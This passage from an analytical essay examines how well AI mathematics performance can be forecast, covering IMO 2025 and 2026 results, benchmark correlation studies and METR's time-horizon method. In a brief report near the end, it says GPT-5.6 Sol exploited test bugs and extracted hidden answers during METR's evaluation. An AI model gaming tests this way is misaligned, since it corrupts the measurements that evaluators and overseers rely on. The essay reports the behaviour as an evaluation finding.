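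Greg Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, compared Chen's solution with the proofs from Google and OpenAI. Chen made the reduction in one sentence, while the models used paragraphs of algebra to show that removing or adding a side line leaves a similar triangle. Burnham guessed that the models had no spatial intuition and needed extra thinking time to find a symbolic argument instead.

Problem 6 is to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving one square uncovered in every row and column. The natural first attempt leaves the diagonal uncovered. Each row then needs a tile on either side of its uncovered square, except the first and last rows, which need only one. That makes 2n − 2 tiles on an n × n grid, or 4048 here, but the minimum is 2112.

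Placing the gaps along the diagonal needs the fewest tiles on boards of up to 3 × 3. On a 4 × 4 board it needs six tiles, but five are enough if the gaps in rows 1 to 4 are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3. A 2 × 2 tile then fits in the middle, and four tiles of two squares each cover the rest.

The same idea works whenever n is a square number k². The gap in row ki + j goes in column kj − i, where i runs from 0 to k − 1 and j from 1 to k. This leaves room for (k − 1)² square tiles of side k, and 4(k − 1) more tiles fill the edges. With k = 45, the total is 1,936 + 176 = 2,112 tiles.

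The harder part is proving that no arrangement does better. The shortest proof, according to Zhang and colleagues, uses the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. The column numbers of the gaps, read row by row, form a sequence of 2025 different numbers. By the theorem, the lengths of its longest increasing and longest decreasing subsequences multiply to at least 2025. Their sum is therefore at least 90, which leads to the lower bound of 2025 + 90 − 3.

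Problem 6 also shows how the programmer's method of computing small cases and guessing a formula can fail. The minimum for an n × n board is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For boards with sides from 2 to 8, that gives 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11. Multiplying n by one and a half, rounding up and subtracting one gives the same numbers. This simpler rule first fails at 9 × 9, where it gives 13 but the minimum is 12. For the board in the problem, it would give 3037. A program could check the 9 × 9 board, which has only 362,880 arrangements of gaps, but a solver who stopped at 8 × 8 would have seen the wrong rule match all seven cases.

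No language model is known to have found 2112 at the time. Burnham inferred this because MathArena's marking scheme gave a point for a construction with the right number of tiles, and no AI system earned that point.

### How much the 2025 contest showed

Burnham went further, arguing from Chen's ratings that the gold medals of 2025 were little evidence of what AI could do in mathematics. The table also gives the points out of seven that publicly available models earned in MathArena's test, and its last column averages the scores of six of those models.

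| 2025 problem | Subject | MOHS | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Five problems were rated 25 or lower, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50. AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the first five. In May, Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 USAMO, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Burnham argued that failure on Problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

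He did see one achievement in the medals, which was greater reliability. The systems had a single submission per problem and still produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a field where no computer could check their work.

Burnham's argument holds up well as a warning about thresholds. The 2025 results would have looked the same whether the hardest problem a language model could solve was rated 30 or 45, so the rise from 35 points to full marks in 2026 could reflect a small improvement or a very large one. But Burnham's focus on the top of the scale leaves out other evidence in the table. The public models found Problem 1, the easiest for people, harder than Problems 3, 4 and 5, and they got almost nothing on Problem 2. This order doesn't match difficulty for humans, but a weakness in spatial reasoning can explain it, because Problems 1 and 2 are both geometric.

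The 2026 contest is a better test of performance on hard problems, but a less exact one because Chen's solution notes for that year give no MOHS ratings. The paper was probably harder than in 2025, since the gold boundary fell by six points. Problem 3, about sharing a stick, was in one of the two hardest slots. Problem 4, the game with the paper triangle, combines combinatorics with geometry. The systems with full marks solved both, and in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5, all four attempts at each problem were accepted.

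Kimi K3 fell short in Cline's test, but it lost points in geometry and number theory rather than combinatorics, and it got full marks on Problems 3 and 4. This is the opposite of the pattern from 2024, though it doesn't prove reliability because the test counted the best of several attempts.

However, neither problem closely resembles the 2025 tiling problem. A model can find the formula for the stick problem from small cases, and the proofs involve only lengths in one problem and sums and differences of angles in the other. In both, a model can replace the picture with symbols, as the 2025 models did on Problem 1. Solving them doesn't show that a system could find a strange pattern of gaps on a large board.

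### What remains of the gap

Much of the apparent weakness in combinatorics arises because combinatorics problems tend to be harder. On Epoch AI's ten-point scale for contest problems, several models released by the summer of 2025 solved more than 95% of the problems at each level up to 5. GPT-5 solved 69% at level 6. No model solved any of the three problems at level 9, which corresponds to MOHS ratings of 40 to 50, and one of those three was algebra. A system that solved all the problems rated below 35 MOHS, and only those, would have no particular trouble with combinatorics, yet on Chen's chart for 2000 to 2024 it would solve 46% of the combinatorics problems and 73% of the others.

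Difficulty explains only part of the difference in success between types of problem. The results on Problems 1 and 2 of the 2025 olympiad suggest that that year's public models had a real weakness in spatial reasoning, and MathArena's geometry scores are consistent with this. Experimental systems worked around the weakness within weeks, probably by using more computation, so it was a poor basis for predicting a long delay. The form of the answer also affected success, mainly when formal tests required proofs in Lean and when other problems required constructions.

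The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI lags on hard problems where the solver must invent an object or arrangement that small cases don't reveal and algebra doesn't lead to, but not the broader claim that it lags on combinatorics. There are few such problems, and full marks in 2026 did not require solving one as extreme as the tiling problem. Zhang and colleagues published ComBench in June 2026, about a month before those full marks. None of the ten models they tested had solved the tiling problem, although its answer had been public for nearly a year.

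## Correlations between coding and mathematics scores across models

Olympiads set too few hard combinatorics problems to show a trend on their own. But researchers have tested hundreds of language models on dozens of other benchmarks, many in coding or mathematics. If models that do well at coding usually do well at mathematics too, a forecaster can use one score to estimate the other.

### Reducing a table of scores to a few numbers

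Principal component analysis is one way to simplify a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers first rescale the columns so that scores vary equally on every benchmark. They then find the first component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

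If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Four benchmarks with correlations of 0.9 give a share of 92.5%. But four unrelated benchmarks still give 25%, and two give 50%, so shares from tables with different numbers of benchmarks are not directly comparable. Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside the variation specific to each benchmark and looks for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that explain the rest. If one factor explains most of this shared variation, researchers call it a general factor.

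A different approach gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score, as a fraction of full marks, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope a determines how fast the score rises with capability. It is steep if the questions are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to hard. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that questions of equal difficulty make a test very sensitive, but only to capabilities near that difficulty. The Elo formula is the same curve with a fixed slope of about 0.0058 per rating point.

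Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They chose every C, D and a to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit; for example, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch AI, which uses the same approach to maintain the Epoch Capabilities Index, therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a gain of 15 points need not mean the same thing at every level.

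### How strong the link is

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied open models not yet trained to follow instructions. Later work covers newer commercial models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores from 2019 to 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, assembled the widest table, from developers' reports and public leaderboards. Greg Burnham analysed the data behind the index in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

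| Study | Sample | Method | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, standard benchmarks | Principal components | First nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | First 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor 75% |
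| Zhu | 96 model settings, 12 benchmarks | Principal components | First 79% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 models, 133 benchmarks, 23% of scores known | Components of the complete parts of the table | First two over 90% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 on | Principal components, with gaps filled from similar models | First about half |

Researchers had reported a general factor before these studies. Zhu recounts that Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests in 591 models, and that Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to describe 29 models on 27 tasks. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the second component gave extra weight to mathematics and coding together, and the third mainly to programming. So mathematics and coding scores varied together beyond what general strength explained, but programming scores also varied independently.

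The closest direct evidence on how coding and mathematics scores correlate is Epoch AI's comparison of 15 benchmarks, since the shares in the table don't measure this correlation. The benchmarks were sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. A coding score therefore predicts performance on a typical benchmark in another category almost as well as on another coding benchmark. The 0.68 figure covers all pairs of different categories, so the correlation between coding and mathematics alone could be higher or lower.

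Krakauer's published weights allow a rough estimate of the correlation between two specific benchmarks. Each component contributes its variance times the two benchmarks' weights, and the correlation is the sum of these contributions. For HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and MATH, a set of competition problems, the first component contributes about 4.50 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.91. The second contributes 0.35 × 0.34 × (−0.43) = −0.05, and the rest are too small to matter much, so the correlation is about 0.86. For HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the same calculation gives more than 0.9.

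Coding scores in this sample are thus more closely related to scores in easy mathematics than to scores in hard mathematics. Krakauer interprets the second component as separating fluent execution from reasoning. It may instead only separate easy tests from hard ones, since scores on easy tests stop rising earlier. Under either interpretation, the component separates some mathematics tests from others rather than separating mathematics from code.

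These coding benchmarks also differ from programming contests. HumanEval is far easier, and SWE-bench Verified, another common benchmark, involves fixing reported bugs in existing software. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention a strong correlation between SWE-bench Verified and two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH-500. This gives some support to forecasting mathematics scores from coding scores, but it is indirect evidence about programming contests.

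### What the general factor leaves out

Burnham's second component, which captures variation left over after the first, was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was at the other end.

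Ho and colleagues found similar misfits with the logistic formula, which predicted SWE-bench Verified scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For a more direct comparison, Epoch AI also calculates separate capability scores from mathematics benchmarks and software engineering benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have consistently scored higher in software engineering than on the general index. Their deficit in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

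A forecaster can't use these separate indices to check whether mathematics and software engineering are advancing at the same pace, because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales each of them to rise as fast as the general index. A forecaster can still use them to spot a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its overall strength, or a sudden jump in one field.

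Burnham describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill requires separate work, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund the work on each. Burnham takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

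The cause of the correlation between coding and mathematics scores matters more for forecasting than for describing existing models. If the correlation comes from an ability that both subjects share, a jump in programming should raise the forecast for mathematics. If it comes from developers choosing to improve both, the jump should raise the forecast only if they are putting similar effort into mathematics, and the correlation could weaken as soon as their priorities change. Experiments that train a model in only one subject can help distinguish these explanations.

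### Removing the effect of release dates

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so two scores can correlate strongly just because both rise over time. A standard formula estimates what remains once the date is taken out. If r is the correlation between two scores, and u and v are their correlations with the release date, the remaining correlation is

(r − uv) / √((1 − u²)(1 − v²))

In Zhu's sample, the average correlation between benchmarks is 0.79, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. If two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and 0.71 with release date, adjusting for the date would reduce their correlation to 0.58. With the same link to the date, Epoch AI's 0.68 would fall to about 0.35, and a correlation of 0.50 would fall to about zero. Individual benchmarks may follow the date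 less closely than the first factor does, which would make the drop smaller.

Zhu also adjusted for release date directly, by predicting each benchmark score from it and repeating the factor analysis on the differences between predicted and actual scores. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, with a 95% interval for the change that runs from a fall of 32.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.3. When Zhu kept only one setting of each model, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. A large general factor therefore seems to remain after the adjustment, though its size is uncertain.

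Zhu's 12 benchmarks include no dedicated mathematics test. The closest is CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. In an exploratory analysis with three factors, CritPt almost completely determined one factor, while tests of practical computer work, including coding from a command line, dominated another. The two factors correlated at 0.67 after the date adjustment. This suggests that models that are better at technical computer work also tend to be better at hard quantitative reasoning, even among models of the same age. But the 0.67 correlation is tentative because Zhu's statistical criterion supported only one factor.

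A model's release date is useful for forecasting, not simply noise to remove. Later models have better training data and methods, and a forecaster has good reason to count on that kind of progress. Since the date alone already accounts for this progress, programming scores are useful only if they predict mathematics scores better than the date does.

Zhu's results for four benchmarks of practical work show that scores on other benchmarks can improve predictions considerably. Release timing and model size explained 46% of the variation in scores among models that Zhu had left out of the fit. The average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. Because the omitted models came from the same period as the others, these results do not test predictions of future scores.

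### Correlations among the best models

Most of these samples mix weak models with strong ones, but forecasters care mainly about the strongest, which are much more alike. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their capability scale, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 units apart.

A narrower range lowers a correlation even if the relation between the two skills stays exactly the same. Suppose that coding and mathematics scores have a correlation r across all models, and that s is the spread of coding scores among the best models divided by the spread among all of them. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation among the best models is

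rs / √(1 − r² + r²s²)

For r = 0.90 and s = 0.3, the formula gives 0.27/√(0.19 + 0.0729), or about 0.53. The table also shows the result for Epoch AI's two medians, but the formula applies only roughly to them because they are rank correlations.

| Correlation across all models | With half the original spread | With 30% of the original spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
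| 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Suppose the mathematics scores of all models have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.90 with coding scores. Predicting mathematics scores from coding scores then reduces the typical error from 20 points to 8.7. Among the best models, mathematics scores have a standard deviation of only 10.3 points, and the typical error is still 8.7, so the coding score helps little in telling these models apart.

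A low correlation between coding and mathematics scores among frontier models weakens the case for forecasting that the current leader in programming will be the first to solve a particular olympiad problem. It is still compatible with a forecast that mathematics scores will improve as capability rises by a large amount.

A narrower range of scores may also explain part of the decline in correlations that Krakauer reports. The average correlation between four benchmarks (HumanEval, MATH, GSM8K and a general knowledge test) was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four released after that. For the last group, the first component explained 64% of the variance, down from a peak of 92%. Krakauer sees signs of specialisation after the arrival of reasoning models, but the correlations would have fallen without any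 specialisation if the later models were all strong and close to full marks on the older tests. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

### Floors and ceilings

The logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends. The next table shows how this affects scores on two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.2, assuming that capability rises steadily and fully determines both scores.

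| Capability | Programming test, difficulty 140 | Mathematics test, difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| 150 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 160 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88.1% |

Equal gains in capability can change the two scores by very different amounts. When capability rises from 130 to 140, the programming score rises by 38 points and the mathematics score by less than two. From 160 to 170, mathematics rises by 38 points while programming barely changes. A forecaster who saw only the first set of results might wrongly conclude that progress in programming does nothing for mathematics, and after seeing the second might think that mathematics had started improving rapidly on its own.

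A score of zero gives only a lower bound on how far a model is from success. If a model solves none of 50 problems, the Wilson interval for its success rate reaches up to about 7%. With a slope of 0.2, the test's difficulty is at least 13 points above the model's capability, but could be 30 or 60 points above. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their scale, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the index. A forecaster would therefore know that a score of 50% was probably at least most of a year away, but not how much longer it might take.

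For the same reason, Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most scores were still close to zero. An extrapolation from these estimates would predict success later than it happens. The zeros on the 2025 tiling problem are an extreme case, because they only put a lower limit on its difficulty.

Two tests in the same subject can differ widely in how close models are to the maximum score. Epoch AI lists a score of 78% for GPT-5 mini on a mock version of the AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. A mapping from coding scores to mathematics scores would therefore have to specify the mathematics test. Scores on most benchmarks reach their ceiling within one to three years, so a mapping based on a single pair of tests would also soon stop being useful.

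### Predicting scores that researchers have hidden

Defenders of the general factor can reply that, despite these problems, it predicts new results well, and probably better than intuition about which subjects are hard for a machine. Researchers test such predictions by hiding some known scores and estimating them from the others.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included some that other researchers had considered unpredictable because performance seemed to jump suddenly from near chance to high. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute, and they remained accurate for 20 models released after the first version of the paper. Similar curves fitted to much weaker models predicted GPT-4's results on tests of multi-step tasks.

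On their far larger table, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. To imitate a real forecast, they also predicted the scores of each of 27 new models from data that predated its release, plus five of its own scores, with a median error of 4.83 points. They note that a different testing set-up alone can move a score by more than five points. The best five benchmarks for predicting all the others included Codeforces but no mathematics test, which suggests that contest programming scores help predict performance well beyond programming.

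A median error does not show how large the worst half of the errors are. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) used the same collection of scores and a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. Its method had a typical error of 0.91 standard deviations, even with up to 15 scores available for each new model. Kernel ridge regression, a simpler technique, did about as well as guessing each benchmark's average. These results are partly due to the table being mostly empty and the test including models that had none of the chosen scores. Together, the two studies suggest that a typical missing score is fairly predictable but that some predictions have very large errors.

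Predictions over time can also fail when progress changes speed. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the capabilities of the best models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, when reasoning models spread. They estimate that the pace changed a few months earlier, in April 2024, when it nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

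Comparing these methods with human intuition is harder, because the studies compare them with averages, dates and computing power rather than with experts' guesses. The general factor at least doesn't rely on what people find hard, because Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' results.

That advantage depends on having the right kind of results. Ho and colleagues estimated that Grok 4 was only 0.14 units below GPT-5 on the index, equivalent to about three months of progress at the frontier, but GPT-5 earned about three times as many marks for its proofs in MathArena's test on the 2025 IMO.

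## Extrapolating by how long problems take people

A forecaster can also compare programming and mathematics by how long problems take people. The forecaster rates every task by the time a skilled person needs for it, then tracks the length of the tasks that machines can complete. This makes the mapping between the two domains very simple, because a programming task and a mathematics problem that both take people 90 minutes count as equally hard.

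### Fitting a time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, developed this method for software tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on the tasks and had models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log2(h/m)))

Here m is the human time for a task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is the Elo curve with the logarithm of time in place of a rating. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average β for its software tasks is about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

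An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. With β = 0.6, a model reaches those odds on tasks about one fifth as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues give OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes.

If the best horizon is H0 today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

and it reaches a task of length T after d × log2(T/H0) months. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024.

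A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on two-hour tasks about half the time on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, on tasks about as long as its horizon, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The nine hours of an IMO count as six 90-minute tasks rather than one long task, because the problems are separate.

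### A ladder and a calculation

When OpenAI announced its gold-level score at the 2025 IMO, its researcher Alexander Wei estimated that top humans need about 0.1 minutes for a GSM8K problem, 1 minute for one from MATH, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. Each step is a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, which takes 10 months if the horizon doubles every three months and 23 months if it doubles every seven. These estimates have no dates, so they can't show which rate is right. The last step also involves more than extra time, because the IMO requires proofs while the other tests require only final answers. Wei described producing these hard-to-check proofs as a separate advance.

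Soon afterwards, a user of an online forum argued that METR's trend had made the gold medal predictable. The user started from o3's 80% horizon of 20 minutes. OpenAI had released o3 about three months earlier, and the user added six months for the delay between building a model and releasing it, for a total of nine months of progress. METR's doubling time for software was by then about four months, but the user shortened it to three because mathematics is easier to check. Three doublings turn 20 minutes into 160, well above the 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. An 80% success rate is also close to the 35 points out of 42 needed for gold that year.

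The next table shows the results for different choices. Each entry gives the 80% horizon in minutes and, in brackets, the chance of solving at least five of six problems. The chances are calculated with a β of 0.6, assuming that the six problems are independent and take 90 minutes each.

| Starting horizon and months of progress | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
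| 20 minutes, 9 months | 160 (82%) | 95 (67%) | 49 (42%) |
| 20 minutes, 7 months | 101 (69%) | 67 (55%) | 40 (35%) |
| 20 minutes, 3 months | 40 (35%) | 34 (28%) | 27 (21%) |
| 10 minutes, 9 months | 80 (61%) | 48 (41%) | 24 (18%) |
| 40 minutes, 9 months | 320 (93%) | 190 (85%) | 98 (68%) |

A horizon that starts at 20 minutes and doubles every seven months stays well short of 90 minutes, and without the allowance for unreleased models it falls short at every rate. The second row may be the most defensible, since OpenAI had reported results for o3 in December 2024, seven months before the IMO. But the chances of gold vary less than a comparison with 90 minutes suggests. The original parameters still leave nearly one chance in five of missing gold, and a forecaster who used the seven-month trend should still have given gold about a 40% chance.

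Another user objected that people making claims about what "was predictable" are tempted to adjust the numbers until they fit. A third doubted that a time horizon measured on software tasks could be applied to the IMO, and calculated from a mathematics result instead. Google's Deep Think had scored about 50% on the USAMO in May 2025. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, reaching 80% on such problems takes two more doublings, which is six months at the fast rate, and the IMO was only two months away.

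This second calculation predicts gold in November rather than July. An earlier medal is still possible under the same assumptions, which give a success rate of about 61% per problem by July and a roughly one-in-four chance of solving five. The outcome therefore fits the first calculation better, but one contest isn't enough to tell which was sounder.

o3's 50% horizon on software tasks was 110 minutes, which is longer than contestants have on average for an IMO problem. The curve therefore predicts that o3 would solve slightly more than half of such problems. The best general-purpose models of mid-2025 solved two of six on the USAMO, so the prediction from software was somewhat optimistic for proofs, but not absurdly so.

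### How far domains differ

The three-month doubling time had some support from shortly before the contest. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. METR ran almost no new tests and instead combined published model scores with measured or estimated human times. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed the software slope of 0.6.

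| Field | Test | Basis for the human times | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own tasks | Mostly timed experts | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Programming problems | LiveCodeBench | One researcher's rule of thumb | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH | One researcher timing himself | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
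| Contest mathematics | Mock AIME | Estimates from the length of the exam | 50 to 200 minutes or more | About 3 months |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld, WebArena | Recorded demonstrations | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software |
| Driving | Tesla's driver assistance | Distances converted to time | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

These figures are encouraging for a forecast from programming to mathematics. If two horizons differ by a factor of four, the weaker field is two doublings behind, or eight months at a four-month doubling time. The horizon for operating a computer is about 50 times shorter, which METR equates to a lag of roughly two years. If the horizons grow at different rates, the error increases with the length of the forecast. After two years, a horizon that doubles every three months has grown 256-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months has little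 more than doubled.

The human times for contest problems are much less reliable than those for software tasks. For LiveCodeBench, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa assigned 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar ones had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For MATH, he attempted 28 questions and got 24 right.

Kwa derived the AIME times from the exam's length, 180 minutes for 15 questions, by assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives a range of about 5 to 24 minutes. METR then adjusted for failure by counting the total time people would spend if they tried a question one after another until somebody solved it. Kwa estimated that a strong contestant has a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the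 last question's time rises from 24 minutes to nearly four hours. An AIME horizon of 100 minutes therefore includes time spent on failed attempts as well as on the successful one.

METR found that models' success rate on LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME falls steadily as the time assigned to a problem increases. But Kwa assigned longer times to problems labelled harder or placed later in the exam. The pattern may therefore show only that models do worse on harder problems, which a difficulty label would have shown just as well.

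On LiveCodeBench, success falls much faster than 0.6 would imply. The slope would match the one for software only if the hard problems took people about 40 times as long as the easy ones, instead of the assumed five. METR thinks this is unlikely and suspects that hard contest problems differ from easy ones in more than how long they take.

### The trend since then

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. That is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be from about two to five months, even with o1's figure held fixed. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to recalculate the trend since 2019, which still had a doubling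 time of 196 days.

Part of the uncertainty comes from noise in the human completion times. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tentatively estimated that correcting for this noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, or two months of progress at the four-month rate. The original task set also had few tasks of the most relevant lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 that take people between one and four hours, the range that includes an IMO problem.

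In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released the following month, was even harder to estimate. METR (2026) found that the model often exploited bugs in the tests or extracted hidden answers. Depending on how METR counted those attempts, the horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, a difference of over four doublings.

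This limit barely affects a forecast about the IMO, because the problems are short. With a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a model would solve a 90-minute problem 89% of the time and all six problems about 48% of the time. On those figures, a single system had about an even chance of full marks in July 2026, and several entered. The limit matters much more for forecasts about research, where tasks take weeks.

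In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an updated assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Contest problems are among the tasks that suit models better, because a judge or a marking scheme can settle whether a solution is right.

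### Minutes and ideas

The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty best when a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can go wrong. A task with twice as many steps then has twice as many chances to fail. METR suggests this as a reason its curves fit, and notes that the philosopher Toby Ord made a similar observation.

In olympiad combinatorics, the average time a problem takes often depends more on how rare the key idea is than on the amount of work. In the 2025 tiling problem, for example, the best pattern of gaps can be described in one line, and nearly all the difficulty is in thinking of it. A contestant who has the idea early may find the construction soon after, while another could work all day without ever having it.

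Problems 2 and 3 of the 2017 IMO show how unstable these time estimates are. The problems have the same MOHS rating, but contestants averaged 2.304 points on Problem 2 and 0.042 on Problem 3, so at most 33% completely solved Problem 2 and at most 0.6% completely solved Problem 3. With 90 minutes per attempt and METR's adjustment for failure, Problem 2 takes at least 4.6 hours and Problem 3 at least 250. At a four-month doubling time, that difference equals almost two years of progress. But much of it may come from the exam's time limit rather than the mathematics, since Problem 2 left contestants little time for Problem 3.

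Leaving out the adjustment doesn't help. For software tasks, METR usually averages the times of the people who succeeded. But nobody can take longer than four and a half hours in an exam, so a very hard problem that few people solve would look only moderately long.

Research mathematicians have the same difficulty when they estimate times. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem in combinatorial topology from Sucharit Sarkar, who asks whether a space built from certain matchings is always contractible (can be shrunk to a point). He and his co-authors took about an hour to prove a weaker property. They spent another two to three hours trying to prove the next one, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. The problem might have taken a fraction of the time if they had looked for a counterexample first.

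Working through many small cases can take a person an hour and a computer a second, so human times overstate how hard that work is for an AI system that can run programs. They may understate the difficulty of finding an idea that small cases don't reveal. Human times also don't fit AlphaProof's 2024 results, since it solved the hard algebra problem but not the one about Turbo the snail.

### From olympiads to research

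In a comment that Willison reproduced in July 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, warned against extending the scale too far. He wrote that IMO contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while high-quality research takes months or years. The likely obstacles he named involve more than extra time: long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought that some or all of them might soon be solved.

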